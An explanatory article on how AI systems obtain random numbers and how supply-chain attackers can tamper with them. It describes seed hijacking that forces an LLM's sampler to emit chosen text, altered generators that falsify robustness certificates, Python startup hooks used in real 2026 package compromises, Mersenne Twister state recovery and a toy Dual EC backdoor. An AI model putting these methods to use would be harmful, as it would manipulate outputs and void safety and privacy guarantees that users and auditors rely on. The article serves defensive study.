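# Trust in the random number generators of AI systems: supply-chain attacks and defences

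## How AI systems use random numbers and who supplies them

A random number generator is a device or program that produces a sequence of numbers that an observer cannot predict. AI systems use such generators constantly. A chatbot needs random numbers to pick its words, and an image generator starts each picture from random noise. The company that runs the system rarely makes these numbers itself. They come from a processor, an operating system and several layers of free software, most of it written by people the company has never met. Anyone who can alter one of those layers may be able to steer what the AI system produces, or void a guarantee about its safety or privacy, without changing the model's weights (the learned numbers that define its behaviour). An attack that reaches its target through a supplier is called a supply-chain attack.

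Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, pointed out that machine learning relies on the compiler, the cloud provider or some other part of the toolchain for its randomness, and that hardly anyone had asked how weak randomness could affect it. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, surveyed 13 frameworks and libraries and found no common method even for choosing a starting value.

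### How a generator works

Most random numbers in computing come from a pseudorandom number generator (PRNG), a deterministic algorithm that expands a short starting value, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The data the algorithm keeps between outputs is called its internal state.

One old family of generators multiplies the current state by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after a division:

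X₍ₙ₊₁₎ = (a·Xₙ + c) mod m

A toy version with a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and the seed 7 is easy to run by hand:

- 5 × 7 + 3 = 38, which leaves 6 after division by 16
- 5 × 6 + 3 = 33, which leaves 1
- 5 × 1 + 3 = 8, which leaves 8
- 5 × 8 + 3 = 43, which leaves 11

The sequence continues with 10, 5, 12, 15 and so on, then returns to 7 after sixteen steps and repeats. Programs usually want fractions between 0 and 1, so they divide each number by m, which here gives 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5 and 0.6875. Anyone else who starts from 7 gets the same numbers.

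The toy's internal state is its last output, so anyone who sees one number can predict all the later ones. Real generators have a much larger state and reveal less of it at a time, but that alone does not make them safe. The Mersenne Twister, a very widely used PRNG, runs through 2¹⁹⁹³⁷ − 1 steps before it repeats. But an attacker who has seen 624 outputs can predict every later one, as Intel (2025) warns in its guide for programmers. Most general-purpose generators produce numbers that look random but are not hard to predict.

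A cryptographically secure generator (CSPRNG) offers both. No feasible computation can distinguish its output from true randomness, as long as its seed stays secret. One common design encrypts each of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key, which acts as the seed. If the seed comes from a small range, an attacker can try all the possibilities, however good the cipher.

A good seed therefore has to come from outside the algorithm. An entropy source is a physical process, such as thermal noise in a circuit, from which a machine collects unpredictable bits. Physical sources tend to be slow, so modern systems typically use them to seed a CSPRNG from time to time, and the CSPRNG generates most of the random numbers.

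### What AI systems do with random numbers

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and code called the sampler uses a random number to pick one. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) illustrates this with a customer-support agent that has four possible next tokens: look up the order (probability 0.637), escalate the case (0.202), ask a clarifying question (0.142) and deny the request (0.019). The line from 0 to 1 is divided into four segments, in that order, each as long as its option's probability. The sampler picks the option whose segment contains the random number. The toy generator's first three fractions all fall below 0.637, so the agent would look up the order. Its fourth, 0.6875, falls in the second segment, so the agent would escalate the case, even though the model and the customer are the same.

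Many image generators start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. The starting noise strongly influences which picture a given prompt produces.

Some safety and privacy guarantees also depend on randomness. In randomised smoothing, an engineer adds random noise to an input many times and counts how often the classifier gives the same answer. The engineer can then certify, with a stated confidence, that no small change to the input would flip the answer. The calculation assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, but Dahiya and colleagues observe that people rarely check this in practice. Differential privacy adds noise to a computation so that nobody can tell from the result whether it used a particular person's data. This noise must have the right distribution and stay secret, since anyone who knows it can subtract it.

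Text watermarks use keyed pseudorandomness. In a common scheme, the sampler feeds a secret key and the preceding tokens into a PRNG, whose output is used to split the vocabulary into a "green list" and the rest. The sampler then slightly favours green tokens. A detector with the same key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens in a text. How much an attacker knows about the split matters a good deal, and *Blind PRNG Hijacking* (2026) covers the case where the attacker knows only part of it or none.

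These uses differ in how visible a failure would be. A user may notice a strange sentence. A false certificate looks like a sound one, and so does privacy noise that somebody else can compute. (Training uses randomness as well, to shuffle data and to set the initial weights, for example.)

### From transistor noise to token

The table follows a random number through a typical Linux server that runs a language model.

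| Step | What it supplies | Whom the deployer trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Physical noise | Raw unpredictable bits | The designer of the noise circuit |
| Processor | Cleaned-up bits, through special instructions | The chip maker, including its later microcode updates |
| Operating system | A pool of entropy and a CSPRNG | Kernel developers, whoever compiled the kernel, and whoever controls the boot process or the host machine |
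| Language library | Seeds and general-purpose generators | The maintainers of Python and NumPy, and the site that distributes their packages |
| Machine learning framework | Fast generators for processors and graphics chips | The framework's developers and those of every library it depends on |
| Sampler | The choice of token | The authors of the serving software, and the operator who configures it |

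In Intel's processors, the raw bits come from transistor noise. A second circuit condenses every 512 raw bits into 128, which seed a CSPRNG built into the chip. Programs read the CSPRNG's output with the RDRAND instruction and use RDSEED to get bits for seeding other generators. The chip tests the noise continuously and is designed to stop issuing numbers if the tests fail.

A deployer can't inspect the chip to check any of this, and chip makers make mistakes. In October 2025 AMD disclosed that on its "Zen 5" processors two of the three forms of RDSEED could return zero far too often while signalling success. The fault was accidental, but software that relied on the success signal could have accepted a string of zeros as a good seed.

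The operating system is supposed to limit the effect of such failures by mixing several sources. Its core, the kernel, hashes the timing of hardware interrupts, keystrokes and disk accesses into a pool, along with the processor's own random bits. Donenfeld, Mackall and Ts'o explain in their notes to the code that once the pool has gathered enough entropy, the kernel turns it into a key for a stream cipher, which supplies random numbers to every program that requests them. They say the kernel periodically refreshes that key as new entropy arrives.

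Whether the Linux kernel has enough randomness depends partly on which sources it is configured to trust. Its source code has one setting for trusting the processor and another for trusting the boot loader (the program that starts the operating system), and both are on by default. The kernel always mixes in the processor's random bits, but the processor setting determines whether they count towards the 256 bits the pool needs before the kernel treats it as ready. With that setting on, the processor can supply all 256 bits very early in start-up, before the kernel has timed a single interrupt. Interrupt timings are credited much more slowly, at about one bit per second or per 64 interrupts, so a server with the setting off might wait some time for a full pool.

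Random numbers are cryptographically secure up to the operating system, but often not in the software above it. Python's standard random module uses the Mersenne Twister by default, and one Python design proposal was motivated by concern that the standard library made serious security errors too easy. Prabhu and colleagues point out that NumPy, the numerical library under much of machine learning, takes its default seed from a secure source but feeds it to a generator that is not secure. PyTorch, a leading machine learning framework, does much the same, so in both libraries the chip's entropy is used only for the seed.

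Speed is one reason to generate random numbers on the graphics chip instead of taking them from RDRAND, the processor's hardware random number instruction. The *topk topp sampler* in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, draws a separate noise value for every token in the vocabulary, divides each token's probability by its noise value and picks the token with the largest result. This method picks each token with exactly the right probability and suits graphics chips well, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it uses 50,000 noise values per generated token, or 200 kilobytes at four bytes each. By Intel's figures, one thread calling RDRAND without pause gets between 70 and 200 megabytes per second, enough for at best about a thousand tokens per second across all users sharing the thread. A generator on the graphics chip has no such bottleneck. The last steps in supplying the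 random numbers also change between versions of vLLM. Newer code has separate paths for different devices, and on ordinary processors it makes its own noise with a small generator named SplitMix64.

The physical noise may never reach the sampler. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility* page, the current engine uses the seed 0 unless the operator sets another. With this default, randomness from the chip and the kernel does not affect which token is chosen, and anyone who reads the documentation knows the seed.

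### Prediction, seed control and substitution

Attackers differ in how much they can do to the numbers, and a defence that stops one may be useless against another.

**Prediction** means that the attacker knows the numbers but cannot change them. Prabhu and colleagues describe a case in TensorFlow Federated, software for training a model jointly on many people's devices. The server adds noise to the combined updates for privacy and derives the seed for that noise from its clock. A participant who can estimate the server's start time to within ten seconds has about ten million candidate seeds to try, one per microsecond (roughly 23 bits of uncertainty). The participant can test them offline, reconstruct the noise and subtract it, so prediction alone defeats the privacy protection. Prediction is less useful against a chatbot. In the toy example, a customer who knew that the next fraction was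 0.6875 could time a request so that the agent escalated it, but could not make the generator produce that number.

**Seed control** means that the attacker chooses the seed and the generator then runs as designed. An attacker could do this with a tampered copy of Python's secrets library, from which NumPy gets its default seeds. In the toy example, the seed 12 yields 0.9375 as the first fraction, and the agent asks a clarifying question. No seed makes the agent's first choice a denial, because the toy generator can't produce a fraction above 0.9375 and the range for denial begins at 0.981. A real generator has far more possible outputs, so the attacker is limited mostly by the search for a suitable seed. If a passage has a one-in-a-million chance of being generated, an attacker who can run the same model on the same prompt would need to try around a million seeds to find one that produces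 it. This tampering is hard to spot afterwards because every number after the seed is a genuine output of the algorithm.

**Substitution** means that the attacker replaces the numbers at the moment of use. The usual tool is a hook, code that intercepts a function call and returns a value of the attacker's choice. *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which malicious code reads the model's probabilities, finds the stretch of the line that belongs to the token it is meant to force, and gives the sampler a number from that stretch. In the toy example, any number from 0.981 up gets the customer's request denied. The attack forced the chosen text in 538 of 540 trials on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Substitution works regardless of the seed or the quality of the generator. You, Yang and colleagues point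 out that the strength of a CSPRNG's cipher is irrelevant if the attacker controls the function that returns the number.

An attacker can also make only a partial substitution. Dahiya and colleagues altered one bit in every 64 inside NumPy's generator, which was enough to falsify robustness certificates. Their attack did not require knowing a particular target token.

More powerful attacks require more access. To predict the random numbers, an attacker may only need to guess a clock reading accurately. Substituting them, as You and colleagues tested, requires code running inside the process that serves the model, with access to the model's probabilities. An attacker with that much access could do plenty of other damage, so whether they would bother with the random numbers depends largely on how much better this would hide the attack than the alternatives.

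### Unpredictable or repeatable

Engineers often want random numbers to be repeatable, so making every one as unpredictable as possible would often get in their way. When a model misbehaves, a developer wants to rerun the same case and see the same fault. An evaluator comparing two versions of a model wants any difference to come from the versions and not from luck. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018) page recommends determinism for experiments, debugging and regression tests (checks that an update has not broken something that used to work), and explains how to fix the seeds. Python, NumPy and PyTorch each need a separate seed because each has its own generator.

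vLLM can spread one model over several worker processes, and some of its speed-up techniques require all of these processes to sample the same tokens. The processes therefore have to share a seed, which is why vLLM does not let the operator leave the seed unset.

Auditors want repeatability for security reasons. If the operator has recorded the seed, an auditor can run the sampler again and see whether it produces the same output, which is called a replay check. According to Hydari and Iqbal, the output is fixed when the weights, the input, the sampling procedure, the numerical environment and the generator's state are all fixed. Several of these are hard to keep fixed in a hosted service. For example, the mix of requests that the server processes together can shift the probabilities slightly even if the seed is the same, so a mismatch may have an innocent cause.

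A CSPRNG with a secret, recorded seed can meet both demands, because its output is unpredictable to outsiders but repeatable for anyone who has the record. Keyed watermarks already depend on a similar arrangement, since the detector has to reconstruct numbers that nobody else should be able to guess. But the record can be stolen, and the deployer must also trust whoever keeps it. Numbers taken straight from a physical source have no seed to record, so the operator would have to store every one of them to replay a run.

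## Where an attacker can enter the supply of random numbers

An attacker can exploit a weakness that developers left in the software by accident, or tamper with the software to create one. Exploiting an existing weakness takes less effort, and Prabhu and colleagues found many such weaknesses in their survey of general machine learning frameworks, libraries for differential privacy and platforms for federated learning (joint training across many devices).

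### Default generators and seeds

The table shows what they found in 13 products. Unless the user changes something, these are the settings that apply.

| Software | Algorithm | Where the seed comes from | CSPRNG available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Mersenne Twister on the processor, Philox on the graphics chip | Operating system (the clock on 32-bit Windows) | Only through an add-on, torchcsprng |
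| TensorFlow | Philox | Operating system | No |
| JAX | ThreeFry | The user | No |
| Keras | That of the framework underneath | A fixed string (doubtful, see below) | No |
| Keras inside TensorFlow | TensorFlow's | A number from 1 to a billion, drawn with Python's random module | No |
| NumPy | PCG64 | Operating system | No |
| scikit-learn | NumPy's | As NumPy | No |
| Opacus (privacy) | PyTorch's | As PyTorch | Yes, torchcsprng, off by default |
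| TensorFlow Privacy | TensorFlow's | As TensorFlow in training, the clock in central aggregation | No |
| Diffprivlib (privacy) | NumPy's, or Python's secrets library | Operating system | Yes, Python's secrets library |
| JAX Privacy | JAX's | The user | No |
| FedML-AI (federated) | PyTorch's | Operating system | No |
| TensorFlow Federated | TensorFlow's | The clock, through TensorFlow Privacy | No |

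The last six products add privacy noise, which Prabhu and colleagues believe strictly requires a CSPRNG. Only Opacus and Diffprivlib offer one. Opacus keeps it off by default because it slows training, and recommends that users develop in the fast mode and switch to the secure mode for the final run. But the secure mode needs torchcsprng, which has not been updated since 2021 and does not work with current versions of PyTorch or Opacus without extra setup. Prabhu and colleagues had to build it by hand for their experiments. An engineer who doesn't want to do that can either stay on old versions and miss later security fixes, or train with noise from an insecure generator.

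TensorFlow Federated inherits its guessable clock seed from TensorFlow Privacy, which uses the clock to seed the noise that the server adds to the combined updates (central aggregation). The weakness in the version of Keras that comes with TensorFlow is instead that it has only a billion possible seeds, or about 30 bits of uncertainty. An attacker who had seen some of the output, such as a network's initial weights, and could test a million seeds per second could try them all in less than 17 minutes.

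JAX requires every user to supply a seed because its developers wanted programs to be reproducible. This can be safe if the user takes the seed from the operating system, but a user who copies 0 or 42 from a tutorial gets a sequence that anyone can reproduce. Prabhu and colleagues worry that the design puts the responsibility on people who may know little about security.

PyTorch uses the Mersenne Twister on processors and Philox on graphics chips. Philox scrambles a counter with a key. This resembles a common CSPRNG design, but Philox's designers simplified the scrambling for speed, and it isn't meant for keeping secrets. Because the two algorithms work differently, the same seed gives different numbers on a processor and on a graphics chip. An auditor doing a replay check therefore needs to know which device generated the numbers.

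In their survey, Prabhu and colleagues report that Keras sets its seed to the string "global_seed" by default, which would give every user the same numbers. But according to Keras' current *SeedGenerator class* page, a random function that receives no seed uses an internal global generator, which produces a new seed for each call. The code starts that generator from a random value. The string may be the label under which Keras stores the generator rather than a seed, or Keras may have changed since the survey. Anyone citing the fixed string as a current weakness would need to check the installed version first.

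The same caution applies to the rest of the table. Prabhu and colleagues used PyTorch 2.8 and Opacus 1.5.4 and warned the developers before publishing, so later releases may behave differently. They also found that most of the products' own generator tests check that a given seed produces the expected numbers. As far as they know, no framework in the survey puts its generators through a full set of statistical tests or reports the results of any.

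### Three targets

Prabhu and colleagues sort attacks by target: the source of the seed, a library the framework depends on, or the framework itself. Each can have existing weaknesses, and an attacker can also compromise it deliberately.

The seed source is already weak if seeds are constant, read from the clock, drawn from a small range or chosen badly by users. An attacker can go further by tampering with the operating system's random number service or Python's secrets library. Prabhu and colleagues think that controlling the seed is enough to damage a model's accuracy, privacy or fairness to different groups.

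Attackers who reach a dependency can alter the algorithm as well as the seed, which also makes backdoors and false robustness certificates possible. The NumPy generator that Dahiya and colleagues altered is an example. Dependencies also have their own dependencies. TensorFlow, for instance, gets its default seeds through a library called TSL, which calls the C++ standard library, which reads from the operating system. Someone who reviews only TensorFlow's own code will not see a change in the libraries or operating system beneath it.

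An attacker inside the framework can do the most, because they can rewrite the functions that use random numbers as well as the numbers. Prabhu and colleagues give the example of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Yuan, Oprea and Tan changed PyTorch-style dropout layers to switch off selected parts instead of random ones, which made the trained model worse at recognising particular classes. Such changes are easier to find than a bad seed, because many people read a popular framework's code and the altered code looks different from the original.

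Existing weaknesses and deliberate compromise need different remedies. A signature can show that a package came from its usual publisher, but it does not stop that publisher from seeding the generator from the clock. A well-designed generator gives no protection if someone replaces it. RNGGuard, the tool that Prabhu and colleagues built in response, substitutes approved generators while the program runs.

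The classification suits training better than a chatbot in operation. None of the 13 products is a program for serving language models, so the survey leaves out the sampler, where You and colleagues carried out their substitution attack. vLLM's default seed of 0 would count as a constant seed under this classification. The survey's list of harms from seed control also leaves out forcing a model to produce a chosen passage.

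### Ways into the software

Most Python developers install software with pip, a program that downloads packages from a public index called PyPI. One command often installs dozens of other packages, because pip also installs the packages that each one needs. Once a program loads a package, the package's code runs with all the program's permissions. It can read the program's memory and change other packages' functions, including the functions that supply random numbers.

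*DiffusionHijack* (2026), which describes an attack on image generators, lists several ways to get a tampered random number generator onto somebody's machine. In the simplest, the attacker registers a package whose name is one letter away from that of a popular package and waits for people to mistype the popular name. A variant exploits AI coding assistants, which sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker who learns which names they tend to invent can register those names.

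Dependency confusion exploits how an installer chooses between packages with the same name. Suppose a company keeps a private package called "companyrandom", version 1.2, on its own server. An attacker uploads a package with the same name to PyPI and labels it version 99. An installer that searches both places may choose the higher version and install the attacker's code, even though the developer typed everything correctly. PyTorch suffered a related attack in December 2022. Its nightly test builds needed a package that PyTorch hosted itself, and for several days pip fetched a malicious package of the same name from PyPI.

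An attacker who can publish under the real name needs neither trick. They may steal a maintainer's password or access token, break into the system that builds the releases, or become a maintainer. Somebody spent about two years earning trust within the project behind xz Utils, a compression library found on most Linux systems, and then put a backdoor into its early 2024 releases. *Blind PRNG Hijacking* cites this case as evidence that such insertions are a practical threat, and argues that randomness has had little attention compared with training data, weights and dependencies.

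Many deployers download a container image, which bundles a program with the libraries and system files it needs, instead of installing packages one by one. Developers usually build an image on top of someone else's, so an attacker who alters a widely used base image affects everything built on it. An attacker can also tamper with a repository on a model hub. The repository may hold a script for running the model as well as the model's weights, and *DiffusionHijack* points out that an attacker can modify the script without changing the weights.

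Once inside, the attacker still has to get at the random numbers. Python makes this fairly easy. A running program can replace any Python function in memory, and it keeps one copy of each module it has loaded, so everyone who uses the module later gets the replacement. Malicious code therefore only needs to run early. It can load NumPy, swap the function that returns random numbers for a hook and wait. The NumPy files on disk stay exactly as their developers published them, so comparing them with the official release reveals nothing. (RNGGuard relies on the same feature of Python to install its own generators, and has to run before the libraries it protects.)

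Python runs some files even earlier, when it starts. It executes any import command in files in its package folder whose names end in .pth, and loads a file called sitecustomize.py if there is one. These features let administrators adjust their installation, but they also let a package run code in programs that never load it. A hook in Python does not affect numbers that compiled code generates and uses internally, as happens on some graphics chips. To change those numbers, the attacker would have to replace the compiled code or the Python function that calls it.

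### Compromised AI packages in 2026

Attackers used this startup mechanism in October 2026 against LiteLLM, a popular gateway that lets programs reach many language models through one interface. The attack traces back to 27 May, when a configuration file in a public repository of the company behind LiteLLM exposed the master key to an internal platform for AI agents. Jensen and Wang (2026) recount in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that the company noticed quickly, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.

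On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the platform. There they found an access token for GitHub, which hosts the company's code. The token belonged to the owner of the whole account, and the attacker used the owner's rights to run jobs that collected more tokens, including those of two engineers. They then tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. This change required reviewers' approval, which the attacker could not get, so they used the owner's token to switch off the requirement.

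A release normally also needs approval from an account tied to a physical device in the company's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any engineer could trigger a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang concede that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule anyway.

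The malicious version 1.107.0 appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October. The company noticed shortly before 13:00, froze the release on PyPI by 13:23 and removed the container images by 14:20, after waking the people who had access to them. Anyone who installed the latest version from PyPI in the roughly 100 minutes before the freeze got the malware.

Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, analysed the package for the security company SafeDep. The package placed three files in Python's package folder. One was a 12-byte .pth file that loaded a program for stealing passwords and keys. Another was a sitecustomize.py that started a background process, which contacted the attacker's server every hour and ran whatever code it received. Both ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one unrelated to LiteLLM. *Inside the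 LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, a Microsoft analysis by Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), also describes the startup hooks and the remote loading of code.

Reading LiteLLM's public source code would not have revealed the malware, because Singh found no trace of it in the repository. The only visible change in the published source archive was an extra line in a build file, which told the build program to include an additional folder. Checking the package's signature would not have revealed the malware either, since LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the package.

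If the model runs on the same machine, code that runs in every Python process and accepts new instructions each hour has the access that You and colleagues needed for their substitution attack. But many companies use LiteLLM only to forward requests to a model elsewhere, and a gateway used this way has no sampler to attack.

Other compromises affected software used directly to serve and train models. NewMaxx (2026), in *xinference PyPI Compromise, What to Do If You Installed It*, relays the security company JFrog's finding that in April three versions of Xinference, a platform for serving models, contained malware that ran as soon as a program loaded the package. *PyPI Package 'Lightning' Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Affecting AI/ML Developers* (Evans, 2026) reports that at the end of that month two malicious versions of the deep learning framework Lightning also ran malware when loaded.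 Developers use Lightning to train models, so this code could have reached the steps that shuffle data and choose initial weights.

Attackers have also hijacked software from large companies. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* that attackers took over the package in November and published two malicious versions in about half an hour. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* describes a program that ran every time Python started and looked for keys to Microsoft's cloud services and GitHub's build system.

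LiteLLM had already suffered one such attack in March, when it had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026). The company tightened its release process afterwards, but the October attacker still got through. This suggests that attackers outside the laboratory can get the access these attacks require.

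### Known tampering with random numbers

The malware that analysts described in these cases stole credentials, and none of the analysts reported a change to a random number generator. Dual EC, a backdoored generator that many products used, is a well-known precedent outside AI.

Seed tampering has been alleged at least once in AI development, though against a colleague with access to the machines and not a supplier. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern whom it accused of sabotaging other researchers' training runs. Five former colleagues later published a statement under their own names. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026) summarises their allegations about the shuffling of training data. The data should have come in a fixed order, so that the team could replay a failed run and find the cause. They allege that the intern made the order depend on the current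 time, after which the faults were no longer reproducible. According to ifeng's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026), the statement also describes scripts that replaced PyTorch files and restored their original modification times to make the damage look like random faults.

The former intern disputes this account. He admits stopping one colleague's programs about five times over roughly ten days, but denies touching anyone else's experiments. A court ordered him to pay ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract; the company had demanded 8 million. The judgment does not settle whether anyone changed the seeds. ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) checked the backgrounds of three named witnesses and found that two were joint first authors on one of the affected projects. It also reported that ByteDance had appealed and the case was continuing.

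If the allegation is true, the attacker made the numbers less predictable to deprive the team of its replay check. The altered version would have counted as an improvement under security advice that considers only whether a seed is hard to guess.

The lack of confirmed cases is strong evidence that attacks are rare only if people would be likely to notice one. Suppose attackers had tampered with random numbers in AI systems five times. If each attack had a nine in ten chance of becoming public, the chance that all five stayed hidden would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. With a one in ten chance of discovery, it would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. These figures are illustrative, but the true chance of discovery is probably nearer the low one, because an altered generator need not contact anyone and its output can look normal. Credential theft is easier to detect because the stolen credentials have to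 leave the machine, and investigators can spot the traffic. Even so, the credential theft in March might have gone unnoticed for longer if the thieves had not made a mistake. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that their .pth file started a new Python process, which ran the same file and started another, until a developer's computer ran out of memory.

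A simpler explanation for the lack of cases is also that ordinary criminals have little reason to attack random numbers. A thief can use or sell a stolen cloud key the same day, whereas a forced sentence or a false robustness certificate is valuable only to someone with a particular victim in mind. An attacker who wanted to influence a specific AI system might have a reason, and would also have more reason to keep the attack secret.

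## Predictable and backdoored generators, and why statistical tests miss them

To stay hidden, an attacker needs random numbers that look normal to everyone else. Many generators produce such numbers without any tampering, and the Mersenne Twister is the standard example.

### Recovering the state of the Mersenne Twister

The Mersenne Twister's internal state is a list of 624 32-bit numbers. To produce an output, the algorithm takes the next number in the list and scrambles its bits, a step called tempering. When it reaches the end of the list, it computes 624 new numbers from the old ones by a fixed, public rule. Each output corresponds to one number in the list, so an attacker who can undo the tempering can copy the list entry by entry.

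Tempering is easy to undo. One of its four steps shifts a copy of the number to the right and combines it with the original by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. Take the eight-bit number 10110110 and a shift of five places. The shifted copy is 00000101, and the XOR of the two is 10110011. The first five bits are unchanged because the copy has only zeros there. The last three bits, originally 110, have been XORed with the first three, 101, to give 011. XORing them with 101 again restores 110 and so the original number. The other steps also combine the number with shifted copies, and an attacker can reverse them similarly. By undoing the tempering on 624 consecutive outputs, the attacker recovers the whole list and can compute every later number.

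An attacker can also work from incomplete outputs. Every bit the Mersenne Twister produces is the XOR of certain bits of its state, so each known bit gives the attacker one linear equation. The state has 19,937 bits that matter, and an ordinary computer can solve that many equations within minutes. Saarinen (2022), in *SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, notes that linear algebra breaks linear feedback shift registers, the family to which the Mersenne Twister belongs, however long they are. Someone who publishes a network's initial weights may reveal about 24 bits of output per weight, so a little over 830 weights could be enough to recover the state.

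A chatbot reveals much less. For example, the customer-support agent described earlier uses a random fraction to pick one of four actions. An observer who sees the action learns only which range the fraction fell in, which may not be enough to determine even its first binary digit.

| Action | Range of the fraction | Binary digits the observer learns for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 0 to 0.637 | None |
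| Escalate | 0.637 to 0.839 | One |
| Ask a question | 0.839 to 0.981 | Two |
| Deny the request | 0.981 to 1 | Five |

The average, weighted by how often each action occurs, is about 0.58 digits per choice. The observer would need about 34,000 choices to collect 19,937 equations, and would have to know the model's exact probabilities for each one. On real servers, other customers' requests also use up numbers in between, and a sampler like vLLM's draws a noise value for every token in the vocabulary but reveals only which token was selected. Recovering a Mersenne Twister's state from chat text alone is therefore unrealistic.

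But the same small leak is enough to identify a seed drawn from a small range. Each choice in the example cuts the number of possible seeds by a factor of about 2.6 on average, so around 22 choices would single out one seed among a billion. An attacker who can run the model could test the candidate seeds offline.

### A sound cipher with a known key

A deliberate backdoor can be very simple. Suppose a package maintainer switches to the common CSPRNG design that encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with AES, the most widely used cipher. The key should be secret, but the maintainer writes a fixed key into the code and keeps a copy.

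The maintainer can now compute the millionth block of output by encrypting the number 1,000,000. If they don't know the counter's current value, they need to see one complete 16-byte block. They can decrypt it to get the counter, then encrypt the next number to get the next block. Predicting the output of the Mersenne Twister requires seeing 2,496 bytes.

No known statistical test can detect this backdoor from the output. A test that reliably distinguished AES output from true randomness would be a serious break of the cipher, and cryptographers have looked for one for more than 25 years. Decrypting the blocks and checking whether the results count upwards would reveal the backdoor, but this requires the key.

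### What statistical tests measure

The best-known collection of tests, SP 800-22 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains 15 tests, which people typically run on a million bits. Each test computes a P-value, the probability that a truly random sequence would look at least as unusual as the tested one in some particular respect. A P-value below 0.01 usually counts as a failure, so even a perfect source fails each test about 1% of the time.

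The simplest test counts ones and zeros. A million random bits contain 500,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 500. A sequence with 501,000 ones has a P-value of about 0.046 and passes, while one with 501,300 ones has a P-value of about 0.009 and fails. The sequence 010101… passes with a perfect score but fails another test that counts how often the bits change. Other tests check for repeated patterns, regular waves or long stretches of the same bit.

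None of the 15 tests measures how hard the next bit is to compute for someone who knows the algorithm. The binary digits of π do well on such tests, although anyone can calculate them. The suite's test for linear structure examines blocks of at most 5,000 bits, which are too short to reveal the linearity of the Mersenne Twister, which has a 19,937-bit state. The generator that Dahiya and colleagues altered to falsify robustness certificates also passed NIST's tests.

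Saarinen found some of the clearest counterexamples among the "reference generators" that SP 800-22 itself describes in an appendix. One computes each new bit as the XOR of the previous bit and the bit 127 places back, so anyone who has seen 127 consecutive bits can continue the sequence by hand. Another outputs its entire state in every block. A third repeats one byte every 1,024 bytes, an obvious statistical flaw that the test suite does not detect. Saarinen concludes that none of the reference generators is secure, yet many pass the tests. Standard ciphers and hash functions also pass, even without a secret seed.

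Saarinen asked NIST to withdraw the document, calling it "not just irrelevant but actively harmful", because companies and researchers present a pass as evidence of security. The document contains no such claim, and Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010) warn in their summary of the 2010 edition that statistical testing cannot replace cryptanalysis, the search for ways to break a design. But the document's full title ends with "for Cryptographic Applications", which encourages people to misread a pass as evidence of security.

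NIST (2022) decided to revise the document instead of withdrawing it, in particular to reject "its use for assessing cryptographic random number generators". NIST's *Crypto Publication Review Project* page, last updated in May 2026, still gives "Revise" as the final decision and lists no newer edition. NIST continues to offer the 2010 text and its software for download, and describes the software as "an experimental system". The tests have problems even for their intended purpose. *Testing the Tests* (Riesinger and Fuß, 2025) documented imprecise constants, wrong example calculations and bugs in the official code.

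Machine learning researchers still cite SP 800-22 as an authority on security. Prabhu and colleagues, for example, recommend it and a cryptography textbook to readers who want more detail on what makes a generator cryptographically secure, though the textbook is the better guide.

Statistical tests are still useful for finding accidental faults, such as a generator that returns long strings of zeros or a faulty conversion from uniform numbers to a bell curve. For deterministic algorithms, Saarinen prefers known-answer tests, which run the algorithm on a fixed input and compare the output with the correct one. Physical noise sources need a different kind of validation, because a good source can produce uneven output and fail the 15 tests.

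### How the Dual EC backdoor works

Anyone who reads the code in the AES example will find a fixed key where there should be a secret one. The designer of Dual EC, which NIST standardised in 2006, could however publish all its code and constants and still be the only one able to predict its output.

A small version, based on a simplification by Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues, in *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators*, needs only remainders. The designer publishes the numbers 5, 8 and 23. At each step, the generator raises 5 to the power of its current state, divides by 23 and outputs the remainder. It then raises 8 to the same power, divides by 23 and keeps that remainder as its next state. Suppose the state is 7:

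- 5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves 17, so the output is 17
- 8⁷ = 2,097,152, which leaves 12, so the next state is 12

Only the designer knows that 8 is the remainder of 5⁶. When the generator outputs 17, the designer computes 17⁶ = 24,137,569, which leaves a remainder of 12. This is the generator's next state, from which the designer can compute every later output, starting with 18. The method works because (5⁷)⁶ and (5⁶)⁷ are the same number. Someone who doesn't know the exponent 6 has to work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8. This is quick with numbers this small, but nobody knows a feasible way to do it on an ordinary computer with numbers as large as those used in cryptography.

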